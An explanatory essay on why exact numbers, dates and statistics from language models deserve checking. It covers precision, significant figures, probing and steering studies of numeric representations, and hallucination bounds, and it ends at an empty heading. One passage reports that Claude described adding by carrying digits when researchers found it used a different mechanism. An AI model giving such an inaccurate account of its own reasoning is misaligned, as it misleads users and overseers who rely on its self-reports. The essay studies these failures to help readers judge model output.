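# Why precise numbers, dates and statistics from language models deserve checking

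## What does an exact figure claim, and where does a language model get it?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When people ask them for a birth date, population, price or percentage, they tend to answer with a specific figure. Many of these figures are correct to the last digit, but others that look just like them are only roughly the right size, and their remaining digits match no record.

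*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a test of models' factual knowledge, includes an example question asking for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. An unnamed model answered 2,111,532 and attributed the number to official figures from the Association of Leading Visitor Attractions (ALVA), a British trade body. The reference answer is 2,111,578.

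ALVA's *Visitor Figures* for 2018 lists 2,111,578 visits to the castle. Historic Environment Scotland, which runs the castle, gave the same number in its press release *Scotland out performs rest of UK for 7th year running* (2019). The model named the right organisation and gave the first five digits correctly, but got the last two wrong. Its figure was off by 46 visits, about 0.002% of the total.

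For most purposes, an error of 46 visitors does no harm. With the model's figure of 2,111,532 in ALVA's table, the castle would still rank twelfth, between the National Museum of Scotland at 2,227,773 and Chester Zoo at 1,969,768. Historic Environment Scotland's *Scotland out performs rest of UK for 6th year running* (2018) gives the 2017 total as 2,063,709, so either number for 2018 yields a rise of 2.3%. A tourism planner could use the model's answer and never notice the error. But a journalist who quoted it as ALVA's official count would attribute to ALVA a number it did not publish, and an auditor comparing it with the ticket records would find it 46 people short.

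The graders disagreed in the same way. The answer was wrong under the test's older instructions, which required a match down to the last significant figure, but right under the revised ones, which allow a tolerance and accept anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Both verdicts are defensible, but the stricter one seems better because the question asked for the exact number.

### Precision and accuracy

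Precision is the fineness of a figure: whether a date goes down to the day or stops at the year, whether a count runs to the last digit or stops at the nearest million. Accuracy is closeness to the true value. JCGM (2008), the joint committee of standards bodies behind the international guide to measurement uncertainty, defines accuracy in much these terms and warns against using the word "precision" for it. (Laboratory scientists also use "precision" for the agreement among repeated measurements, which is a separate matter.)

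An answer can be accurate without being precise, or precise without being accurate. "About 2.1 million" is a coarse but accurate answer to the castle question, and "3,482,916" would be a precise but badly inaccurate one. The model's actual answer, 2,111,532, is closer to the true count than "2.1 million", which misses by 11,578 visitors, about 250 times as far. Yet few people would call "about 2.1 million" false, while 2,111,532, offered as the exact number, is plainly false.

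By convention, readers can take a rounded number to cover every value that rounds to it. Someone who writes 2.1 million commits to a value between 2.05 and 2.15 million, and the true count falls in that range. Someone who writes 2,111,532 and calls it exact commits to a single value. Each extra digit makes the range ten times narrower, so a writer can give a figure closer to the truth than the rounded one and still claim too much precision.

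A date can be correct at more than one level of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, point out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer the question of when Barack Obama was born. They propose scoring each answer for accuracy and informativeness. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches a correct answer at any level of detail and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is 0 for a wrong answer and exp(−λ(i − 1)) for a correct one, where i is the level of the match, counted from the finest, and λ is a number the evaluator picks to set how heavily to penalize coarser answers. A correct full date therefore scores 1 on informativeness, and a correct answer one level coarser scores exp(−λ). A wrong full date scores 0 on both measures, even if its year is right and the year alone would have scored above 0 on both.

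### Significant figures

Significant figures are the digits of a number that carry information about its size. Counting starts at the first non-zero digit, so 0.084 has two. A zero after the decimal point counts if a non-zero digit comes before it, so 2.0 also has two. Zeros at the end of a whole number are ambiguous. ALVA lists 819,000 visits to Shakespeare's Globe for 2018, in a table that gives most figures to the last digit. The figure may be exact, but it was more likely rounded, in which case only the 8, 1 and 9 are significant.

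Measurement laboratories have a firm rule for how many digits to report. *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019), from the American standards institute NIST, explains it with worked examples. If a technician calculates the volume of a flask as 2000.714431 millilitres, with an uncertainty of 0.084024, she first rounds the uncertainty to two significant figures, 0.084. She then rounds the volume to the same decimal place, giving 2000.714 ± 0.084. She drops the last three digits of the original volume because the measurement isn't precise enough to justify them, even though the arithmetic was correct.

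The model's number for the castle and the official one share their first five digits, but rounded to five significant figures they become 2,111,500 and 2,111,600. The finest rounding at which they agree is four significant figures, which gives 2,112,000.

In everyday speech, people follow a looser version of the laboratory rule and give the digits they can support. Yona and colleagues use the example of a birthday. A parent gives a full date for their own child's birth, only a year or a decade for a half-familiar celebrity's, and "I don't know" for a stranger's. Psychologists including Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, and Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) have studied this trade-off between detail and the chance of being right. Because speakers mostly keep to the convention, listeners can infer from an exact figure that the speaker looked it up,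 counted, or has good reason to remember it.

Official figures do not always justify that inference either. ALVA lists 2,227,773 visits to the National Museum of Scotland in 2018, while the *Annual Report 2018* (2021) of ASVA, the equivalent Scottish association, lists 2,227,779. ALVA's table also gives the Glencoe Visitor Centre and the Culloden battlefield 213,343 visits each but different growth rates, which looks very much like a copying error. Still, a reader can trace these figures to a document and dispute them with whoever compiled it.

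### How a model writes a number

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A number as long as 2,111,532 usually takes several tokens, for instance "2", a comma, "111", another comma and "532", though the split varies by model.

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B, an example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters after each round to make the true continuation slightly more probable. The model picks up facts in the process. It learns some arithmetic by learning to continue "The square root of 4 is" with "2", and some literary history by learning to complete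 a sentence about *A Room of One's Own* with "Virginia Woolf". OpenAI stresses in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) that the parameters reflect patterns in the training text and are not a stored copy of it. The model therefore has no table of visitor numbers in which to look up Edinburgh Castle.

When a user asks a question, the model turns the tokens so far, called the context, into probabilities for the next one. It does this in layers. At each layer it computes a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them long. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update, in slightly simplified notation, as

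h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The term a(ℓ) comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens in the context, and f(ℓ) comes from a feed-forward network, which does further computation on that one position. Each layer adds these two terms to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The context can affect the next token only through that final hidden state, as *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) also notes.

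Then the system picks one token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the system picks "all", it adds the word to the context and the model computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. This repeats until the answer is complete. Because picking a token usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers.

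A model produces a long number by the same cycle. When it reached the last group of digits in the castle answer, "2,111," was already in the context, and the model had to choose among possible continuations. If it split the number as above, its only error was one token, "532" instead of "578". A reader can't tell from the printed token whether it was nearly certain to be chosen or was one of many candidates with similar odds.

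### Four origins of a figure

A model may recall, estimate, calculate or copy a figure in its answer. It generates the digits the same way in every case, but the basis for the figure differs.

A language model answers from memory when it relies only on what training left in its parameters, without searching or consulting documents. It recalls a figure when training has fixed the digits there firmly enough for the model to reproduce them. Obama's date of birth is probably one such figure, because so many web pages include it.

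Someone who doesn't know how many people visit Edinburgh Castle can estimate the number from less specific facts. The castle is a famous paid attraction in a capital city, and in 2018 the Tower of London drew 2,858,336 visits and Stonehenge 1,555,868, so two million or so would be a sensible guess. A person who reasons like this normally says "about". A language model may write out the same reasoning or give only the resulting number, and nothing in the way it generates text forces it to round.

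A language model can calculate a figure from other figures, and the result can look more precise than the figures it came from. In the SimpleQA Verified material, one model was asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. It answered that she managed three a minute, "which translates to 180 stars per hour". The reference answer was 200. The multiplication is correct, but "three a minute" has one significant figure, and 180 rounded to one significant figure is 200. A calculated figure can also depend on a convention. For the tenure of P. N. Bhagwati as Chief Justice of India, from 12 July 1985 to 20 December 1986, a model gave 1 year and 162 days, while the reference answer was 1 year and 161 days. The extra day comes from counting both the first day and the last.

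A model can copy a figure only if the source is in its context, either because the user pasted it in or a search tool fetched it. If ALVA's table were in the context, the model would only have to reproduce 2,111,578 from the right row.

The model probably did not copy the castle figure, even though it wrote "according to the official figures". Haas and colleagues designed the test for models without search, and the number does not match the table. Pure estimation also seems unlikely. Somebody who knew only that the count rounds to 2.1 million, and picked a whole number in that range at random, would land within 46 of the true count about once in a thousand tries. Those odds are weak evidence, though, because Haas and colleagues picked the case to illustrate near misses. Most likely, the leading digits were recalled and the last ones came from whatever continuation the model generated. Some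 page in the training text may also have misprinted the number, and the answer alone is not enough to tell.

An ungrounded figure is a stated value whose exact digits are supported by neither a stored fact nor a source. A figure that the model correctly calculates from grounded figures is also grounded, up to the precision they allow. On the most likely reading, 2,111,532 is ungrounded, though "about 2.1 million" would have been grounded. Whether a figure is grounded doesn't settle whether it is true. A model that guesses a birthday will sometimes be right, and if a model faithfully copies ALVA's 213,343 for both Glencoe and Culloden, both figures are grounded but one is probably wrong.

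A model can also abstain, either by declining to give a figure or by writing that it does not know. Asked how many years the character Burt had worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, one model replied that the show never gives an exact number, only that he had been there a very long time. The reference answer was 7. A coarser answer, which people give constantly, is an option between abstaining and giving an exact figure.

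Choosing well among these options depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model has 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers and about eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Confidence in a figure means little unless the precision is specified. A well-calibrated model might have 99% confidence in "about 2.1 million visitors" but almost none in any particular last two digits.

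## Do models store exact figures or approximate magnitudes?

The model that got the last digits wrong in the Edinburgh Castle answer may have learned only the rough size of the count and filled in the rest, or it may have learned the exact count and reproduced it badly. A model's hidden states might show which happened, and anyone can inspect them if the developer has published the model's parameters. Most research on the question has used such models, usually with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and they are much weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026.

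### Reading a birth year from hidden states

Researchers usually start by training a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate a quantity from a language model's hidden states. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, trained probes on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took six numeric properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts: year of birth, year of death, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they drew 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the model's answer and its hidden state at the last token of the name, about a third of the way through the layers.

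That hidden state is a list of 5,120 numbers. An ordinary regression with 5,120 inputs and only 1,000 examples can fit anything, noise included, so Heinzerling and Inui used a method called partial least squares. It looks for a few directions in the hidden states that vary together with the model's answers. A direction is a fixed set of 5,120 weights. Multiplying each number in the hidden state by its weight and adding up the results gives one score, t. With k directions, the probe's prediction is

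ŷ = c₀ + c₁t₁ + … + cₖtₖ

The usual measure of how well this works is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy rule that gives the average answer ȳ for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives an R² of 0. Because R² is calculated from squared errors, it can make a fit look tighter than it is. The typical error, as a share of the standard deviation of the answers, is √(1 − R²). For birth years, R² was 0.91, so the typical error was √0.09, or 30% of the standard deviation.

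| Property | Directions used | R² | Leftover error as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 7 | 0.91 | 30% |
| Year of death | 12 | 0.84 | 40% |
| Latitude | 10 | 0.82 | 42% |
| Longitude | 17 | 0.79 | 46% |
| Population | 5 | 0.79 | 46% |
| Elevation | 3 | 0.43 | 75% |

The paper lists a sample of ten of the people, born between 1590 and 1957, whose birth years have a standard deviation of about 107 years. If the full set has a similar spread, the probe's typical error is about 32 years, which would place Popper's birth between 1870 and 1934. When asked directly, the model correctly gives 1902.

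The signal is still real, since it disappeared when Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers among the entities or replaced the hidden states with random ones. Results for other models were similar. R² for birth years was 0.90 in Llama 2 7B, 0.89 in Mistral 7B and 0.75 in Falcon 7B, while R² for elevation was below 0.45 in all of them.

Heinzerling and Inui trained the probe to predict the model's own answers, right or wrong, so these scores don't measure the model's factual accuracy. If Llama 2 gives the wrong year for somebody, a perfect probe would give the same wrong year. The leftover 30% measures how much a few directions, at one token and one depth, fail to capture. It doesn't measure something missing from the model, because the model computes its answer from its hidden states. By the time it prints the last digit, those states have fixed the whole year, apart from any chance in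 picking tokens.

### Steering the answer

A probe shows only that a hidden state correlates with an answer. To test whether the model uses the directions, Heinzerling and Inui used a technique called steering. They added a multiple of one direction to the hidden states in five neighbouring layers, at the name and the tokens next to it, and observed the model's answer. The multiple ranged from −1 to 1, scaled so that the extremes matched the range they had seen in real examples.

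A push of 0.2 along the first direction left the model's answer for Popper's birth year at 1902. A push of 0.3 changed it to 1929, 0.5 to 1932, and 0.7 to 1941. Pushing the other way gave 1887, 1882, 1619 and then 1888. Pushing along the second direction raised the answer as far as 1955, but pushing in reverse left it at 1902. The answer for the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, or fell to 25,000 and then 12,000. Heinzerling and Inui note that China once had 1.3 billion people and the Earth 7.5 billion, and they suspect that the model defaults to numbers that are common in its training text.

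The year 1929 is a very clear example of an ungrounded figure. The researchers added no fact about Popper. They only pushed the hidden state towards "later", and the model returned an exact year with no sign that it was baseless. The populations were rounded to two significant figures, but they also came without an "about". This lack of qualification is partly due to the prompt, which required a one-word answer.

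As the push grew, the answer stayed at 1902 and then jumped by 27 years. If the model simply converted a position on an internal scale into a year, a small push should have given 1905 or 1910. One plausible reading is that the model stores the exact year separately from the rough position and keeps giving that year until the push becomes too strong. Heinzerling and Inui name tokenization and common numerals as plausible factors but leave a detailed study of the pattern to later work.

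A stronger push along a direction tended to give a larger answer when tested on 100 people or places per property that the probes had not seen. The rank correlation between the two, which equals 1 when the order is perfect, averaged 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.88 for elevation. Elevation's correlation was high even though its probe was by far the worst, so how well a probe fits is a poor guide to how much a direction influences the output.

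The directions were not very specific either. Pushing along a birth-year direction also changed the model's answers about years of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Averaged over all properties, the intended effect in Llama 2 13B was 0.85 and the side effect on other properties was 0.58. In the smaller Llama 2 7B the two were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But it suggests that part of what the probes found is a general representation of "larger" or "smaller", which the model turns into a year or a head count depending on the question.

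### Compressed number lines

If models store approximate magnitudes, the spacing of those magnitudes determines where the imprecision does most harm. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models short prompts containing numbers close to powers of ten (100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on). They reduced each hidden state to a position on a single line, then looked at the gaps between neighbouring groups of numbers.

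They summarised the gaps by fitting the i-th gap to α·βⁱ, where the scaling index β is the factor by which the gap grows with each step to the next power of ten. On an ordinary ruler, the distance from 100 to 1,000 is 900 and the distance from 1,000 to 10,000 is 9,000, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase takes up the same length, so β is 1. A β of 2 falls between these two scales. A β below 1 means that large numbers are squeezed together even more than on a logarithmic scale.

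| Model | β, unsupervised method | β, supervised method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Principal component analysis, the unsupervised method, finds the line along which the hidden states differ most, without using the numbers' values. The supervised method, partial least squares, does use them. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust the first more, because fitting a line to the true values tends to stretch it to match their spacing. That seems right, but for every model, how compressed the number line appears still depends on the method. Mistral's line is almost perfectly logarithmic by one method and stretched beyond even spacing by the other, where the uncertainty is very large (plus or minus 8).

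A control experiment further weakens some of the results. Longer numbers take more tokens, so a model might be tracking length instead of size. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random strings of letters. In Pythia, the strings lined up almost as well as the numbers (rank correlation 0.89 against 0.94) and had nearly the same β (0.53 against 0.54). They stress that a single line captured about twice as much of the variation for numbers as for letters. Still, length could explain much of the compression, at least for Pythia.

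*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives firmer evidence from three newer models: Llama 3 8B, a later version of Mistral 7B, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in short sentences and measured the distance between the models' hidden states for each of the 325 pairs. In the best layers of Llama, differences between the numbers' logarithms accounted for 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, while plain differences accounted for 14 to 32%. Logarithmic differences fit the distances better than plain differences in every layer of the upper half of all three models.

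The likely reason is that small numbers appear more often in the training text. Cacioli searched 500,000 web documents, counted about six million whole numbers up to 1,000, and found that a number's frequency falls roughly as n^(−0.77), so a number ten times as large appears about a sixth as often. A system with limited capacity does well to distinguish finely between common small numbers and more coarsely between rarer large ones. Cacioli notes that the evidence is only correlational, because nobody retrained the models on text with a different mix of numbers.

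On a logarithmic scale, an error of a given size is a fixed percentage of the original number, so it is a larger amount for a larger number. Heinzerling and Inui's sample includes the German town of Plön, with 8,914 people, and the Indian state of Tripura, with 3,665,958. Their base-10 logarithms are 3.950 and 6.564. If a model's internal position for each were 0.05 too high, both estimates would be about 12% too high, since 10^0.05 is about 1.12. The estimate for Plön would be about 10,000, which is some 1,100 people too many. The estimate for Tripura would be about 4.11 million, which is nearly 450,000 too many and an error about 400 times as large.

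This compression has little effect on years. The year 2000 is only 1.25 times the year 1600, and a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over such a short range. Cacioli uses the same point to reconcile the logarithmic findings with earlier work in which evenly spaced probes did well. Compression matters for populations, prices, distances and visitor counts, which range over many powers of ten.

For real facts, the results depend on the model. AlQuabeh and colleagues asked two Llama models for about 1,000 birth years and populations and kept only the correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe with a single direction ordered birth years fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, and populations less well, at 0.63. This agrees with the gap that Heinzerling and Inui found. AlQuabeh and colleagues sensibly suggest that populations are harder because they change and sources disagree about them,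 while a person has only one birth year. But in the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the gap reversed, with correlations of 0.03 for birth years and 0.62 for populations. The probe found practically no order in the birth years, even though the model had answered all those questions correctly.

### Evidence for exact digits

A different group of experiments found exact values in hidden states by looking for digits instead of magnitudes. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with Llama 3 8B's addition errors. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. If the model added approximate magnitudes, its wrong answers should be close to the correct one, such as 831 or 834. It was more likely to write 633 or 823, with only one digit wrong. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last one.

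They then trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using the numbers from 1 to 2,000. Each probe looked for one decimal digit, and placed the ten possible digits around a circle like the hours on a clock face:

digit d → (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

Together, the digit probes recovered every digit of a number they had not seen in training about 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Levy and Geva also tried reading the whole value at once from a single circle with 2,000 positions, but that probe was right less than 1% of the time, even though it used the same hidden states. A researcher who used only the second probe would have concluded that the models hold no exact value.

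Levy and Geva also tested whether the model's circular representations of digits influence its output. Moving a hidden state to the opposite side of the tens-digit circle should add 5 to that digit, wrapping around after 9, and so turn 375 into 325. In Llama, when the prompt asked for the number plus zero, the edit gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance, and something close to it about half the time. So the digit circles affect what the model writes, but, as Levy and Geva note, the many partial failures suggest that they are not its only record of the number.

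Storing a number's digits separately makes it less vulnerable to small errors. If a model stores 120 as a single magnitude and a calculation adds 1% noise, the result may be 121. The same noise is too small to change any of the digits if the model stores 1, 2 and 0 separately.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues extended this to six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, and to ordinary text about subjects such as cooking and medicine. They built their probe on the assumption that hidden states vary in waves as a number grows, like clock hands turning at different speeds, with a slow hand giving the rough size and a fast one the last digit. The probe recovered exact whole numbers from 0 to 999 with more than 90% accuracy in most layers and models. For longer numbers, which are split into several tokens, they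 tried to recover the earlier tokens from the hidden state at the last one. In a small Llama model, the probe recovered the second-to-last token 99% of the time, compared with about 50% at best for a general-purpose tool. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, which in these models means a billion or more.

Cacioli's experiment is weak evidence against the idea that models store individual digits. Size explained 55 to 63% of the structure and digits only 8 to 15%, but the digit measure was how many digits each number had, not which digits they were. Every number above 15 in the set of 26 also ended in zero, so the experiment could hardly have detected whether models store the last digit separately.

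### One path for size, another for the last digit

Models can also combine a number's rough size with its exact digits. Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced part of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, made of "features" that each respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. They mapped which features drive which others, then checked the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

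Researchers who traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The first path narrows the sum to a range, and the second allows any number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school, but the researchers found no such procedure.

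The same last-digit features were also active in text that contained no explicit sum. One example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The model combined features for journals founded around 1960 with features for journals founded in a year ending in 0, then used its addition features. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

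This case is closer to the castle figure than any sum is, because a reader would assume the model had recalled the year in a reference. Instead, the model combined a rough part and an exact part, and when the exact part was wrong, the result was still a believable year with the right first three digits. But this is one example, and the researchers chose it because their method worked on it. They report that their maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not that they are typical.

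### What a rough reading leaves open

A model can have access to an exact number even when a probe recovers only a rough value. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) probed for the size of numbers that appeared in the prompt. In Mistral 7B, their best probe had a median error of 2.3% on simple artificial prompts and 19% on text from scientific papers. For the castle's 2,111,578 visits, errors of that size would be about 49,000 and 400,000 visits. Every digit of the probed numbers was in the model's context and available to copy, so the imprecision came from the probe or from where in the model it was applied.

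A model does not necessarily use the information a probe can find in it. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A probe on the hidden states identified the larger number 94 to 99% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-8B, scored 70%, against 99% for its probe. Cacioli found that changing the direction that encodes number size in an early layer of Llama shifted its comparisons about four times as much as a random change did. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the same kind of change had barely more effect than a random one.

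A model may also store the same quantity in more than one way. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, studied this mainly in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They asked the model for the current year directly, and also inferred it from grammar by finding the year at which the model switches from continuing "In [year] there" with "was" to preferring "is" or "will". After training, both methods gave nearly the same year. But a prompt that stated a different year changed the direct answer 94.6% of the time and the grammatical one only 1.7% of the time, so someone who probed or edited only one of them would have missed the other.

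A model's hidden state may hold the size of a number before it holds the digits. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) had Llama 2 7B continue series of numbers, and probed it before it had written any digit of the next one. The probes identified the coming number's order of magnitude more than 90% of the time, and also predicted how widely the model's answers would vary if it answered repeatedly. They were least accurate at predicting the number the model would write if it took the likeliest digit at each step. For values between −1 and 1, the typical error was about 0.12 for that number and 0.08 for the average of the model's possible answers. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the single answer is partly a by-product of writing digit by digit. However, the model was forecasting, so it had no stored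 exact answer to recall.

Models very likely store exact figures in some form for well-known facts. Llama 2 13B gives 1902 as Popper's birth year, and a rough sense of "around 1900" would not reliably produce that year for him and the right years for many others. For obscure facts, the steering experiments show that a rough position is enough to make a model produce a complete figure, but they don't show how often this happens without steering.

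Newer models may differ. Yuchi and colleagues could test only the outputs of GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, because its hidden states are not public. Outside researchers face the same limit with the leading commercial models of late 2026.

None of these studies used digit probes on a figure recalled from training, such as a visitor count. Heinzerling and Inui studied recalled facts, but with probes suited to rough sizes. Levy and Geva, and Štefánik and colleagues, used probes that can read exact digits, but only on numbers in the prompt or the results of sums. If such a probe could read the correct final digits, "78", from the hidden state at the words "Edinburgh Castle", the model would seem to have stored the exact count but reproduced it wrongly as 2,111,532. If the probe did no better than chance across many such counts, at every layer and token, the case that models remember a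 rough size and invent the last digits would be much stronger.

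## Why does a model write an exact figure when it knows only a rough one?

A model whose hidden states encode only the rough size of a number could write "about 48,000" or "I don't know", but it often writes something like 48,317 instead. This is partly due to how models generate text, but their training text and the tests developers use to compare them probably matter more.

### Picking digits one at a time

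Harnby is an invented town with 48,261 inhabitants. A hypothetical model has learned from its training text only that the population is between 48,000 and 49,000. A user asks the model for the exact population. To keep the example simple, the model writes one digit per token and always picks the most likely digit.

| Already written | Next token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 4 | 0.98 |
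| 4 | 8 | 0.90 |
| 48 | , | 1.00 |
| 48, | 3 | 0.14 |
| 48,3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 48,31 | 7 | 0.13 |

If the model had no preference at all among the ten digits, each would have a probability of 0.10, so it is close to indifferent about the last three. It has to pick them anyway. After "48," an English number needs three more digits, and the model can't leave one blank. The probability of the whole number is the product of the steps:

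0.98 × 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.14 × 0.12 × 0.13 ≈ 0.0019

So the model gives an 88% probability to a number that starts with "48," and about 0.2% to 48,317 itself. The answer contains the tokens but not their probabilities, so the user can't see that the last three digits were much less probable than the first two. Asking again doesn't help, because this model always picks the most likely digit and will repeat 48,317 every time.

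The model could warn the user with "about", but that word normally goes before a number, so the model would have to write it before reaching the digits it was unsure of. That may be possible, since Piskorz and colleagues predicted the spread of a model's answers before it had written any digit. The model could also round to 48,000 or add a caveat afterwards. So writing token by token explains why a model fills in every digit once it has started an exact number, but not why it starts one.

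The most likely reason is how the training text is written. Encyclopedias and census tables usually give a town's exact population, so an exact figure is the normal way to continue "Harnby has a population of". A model can learn to write exact figures from the entries for thousands of other towns, but it can't learn Harnby's last three digits that way.

### Facts without a pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical version of this argument. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement from a language model. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, none of which is in autumn, when his birthday falls.

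OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, compares such questions to guessing a pet's birthday from its photograph. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it sees enough labelled photographs, but no number of examples will teach it to tell birthdays, because a pet's appearance is unrelated to its birthday.

The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors. An examiner uses the model to sort them, and accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

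error rate ≥ 2 × (share the examiner missorts) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text.

If a model has no information about a birthday, it might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the examiner rejects them all, including the right one. The examiner is therefore wrong about the true half of the mixture, which makes its error rate 1/2. V is 2, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid, and δ is 0, because no response is above the cut-off. The formula gives an error rate for the model of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

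Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are like this using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of things that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday the text never gave, and nobody can work out those dates from other people's birthdays. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The birthdays mentioned once are used only to estimate this share, and the model may have memorised many of them.

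The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the once-seen share, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about 0.5 percentage points each, which leaves 19% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the correction for sample size alone is 90 percentage points and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so for large samples their bound is nearly as high as any bound could be.

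The theorem assumes that every correct answer is random, is unrelated to the others, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training text has no errors and consists of questions and answers from the same pool as the questions the model is later asked. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the text, several ways of writing a fact, or a different pool of questions would tend to make real models worse.

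A developer can escape only the condition that δ is small. A model that said "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question would make no errors, but δ would be large because the model would say this much more often than its training text does. Training on text alone pushes δ down, because it rewards a model for matching how often each kind of continuation occurs. If a date nearly always follows "was born on", the model will nearly always supply one.

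Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound that did not include questions or abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cite follow-up experiments that largely confirm the link between hallucination and facts seen only once in training. They also note that this link does not easily explain why models have often invented references, since scholars and publishers mention a paper's title many times and few titles should be seen only once. They suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles. The bound is a minimum, so real error rates can be much higher.

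The theorem applies only partly to populations, and it fits their last digits better than their first. A cathedral, a university or a large railway station gives a clue to a town's rough size. But the last three digits are close to random, and no list of other towns would reveal whether Harnby's population ends in 261 or 317. Under the theorem, all errors also count equally, so 48,317 is as wrong as 90,000.

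### The value of a guess

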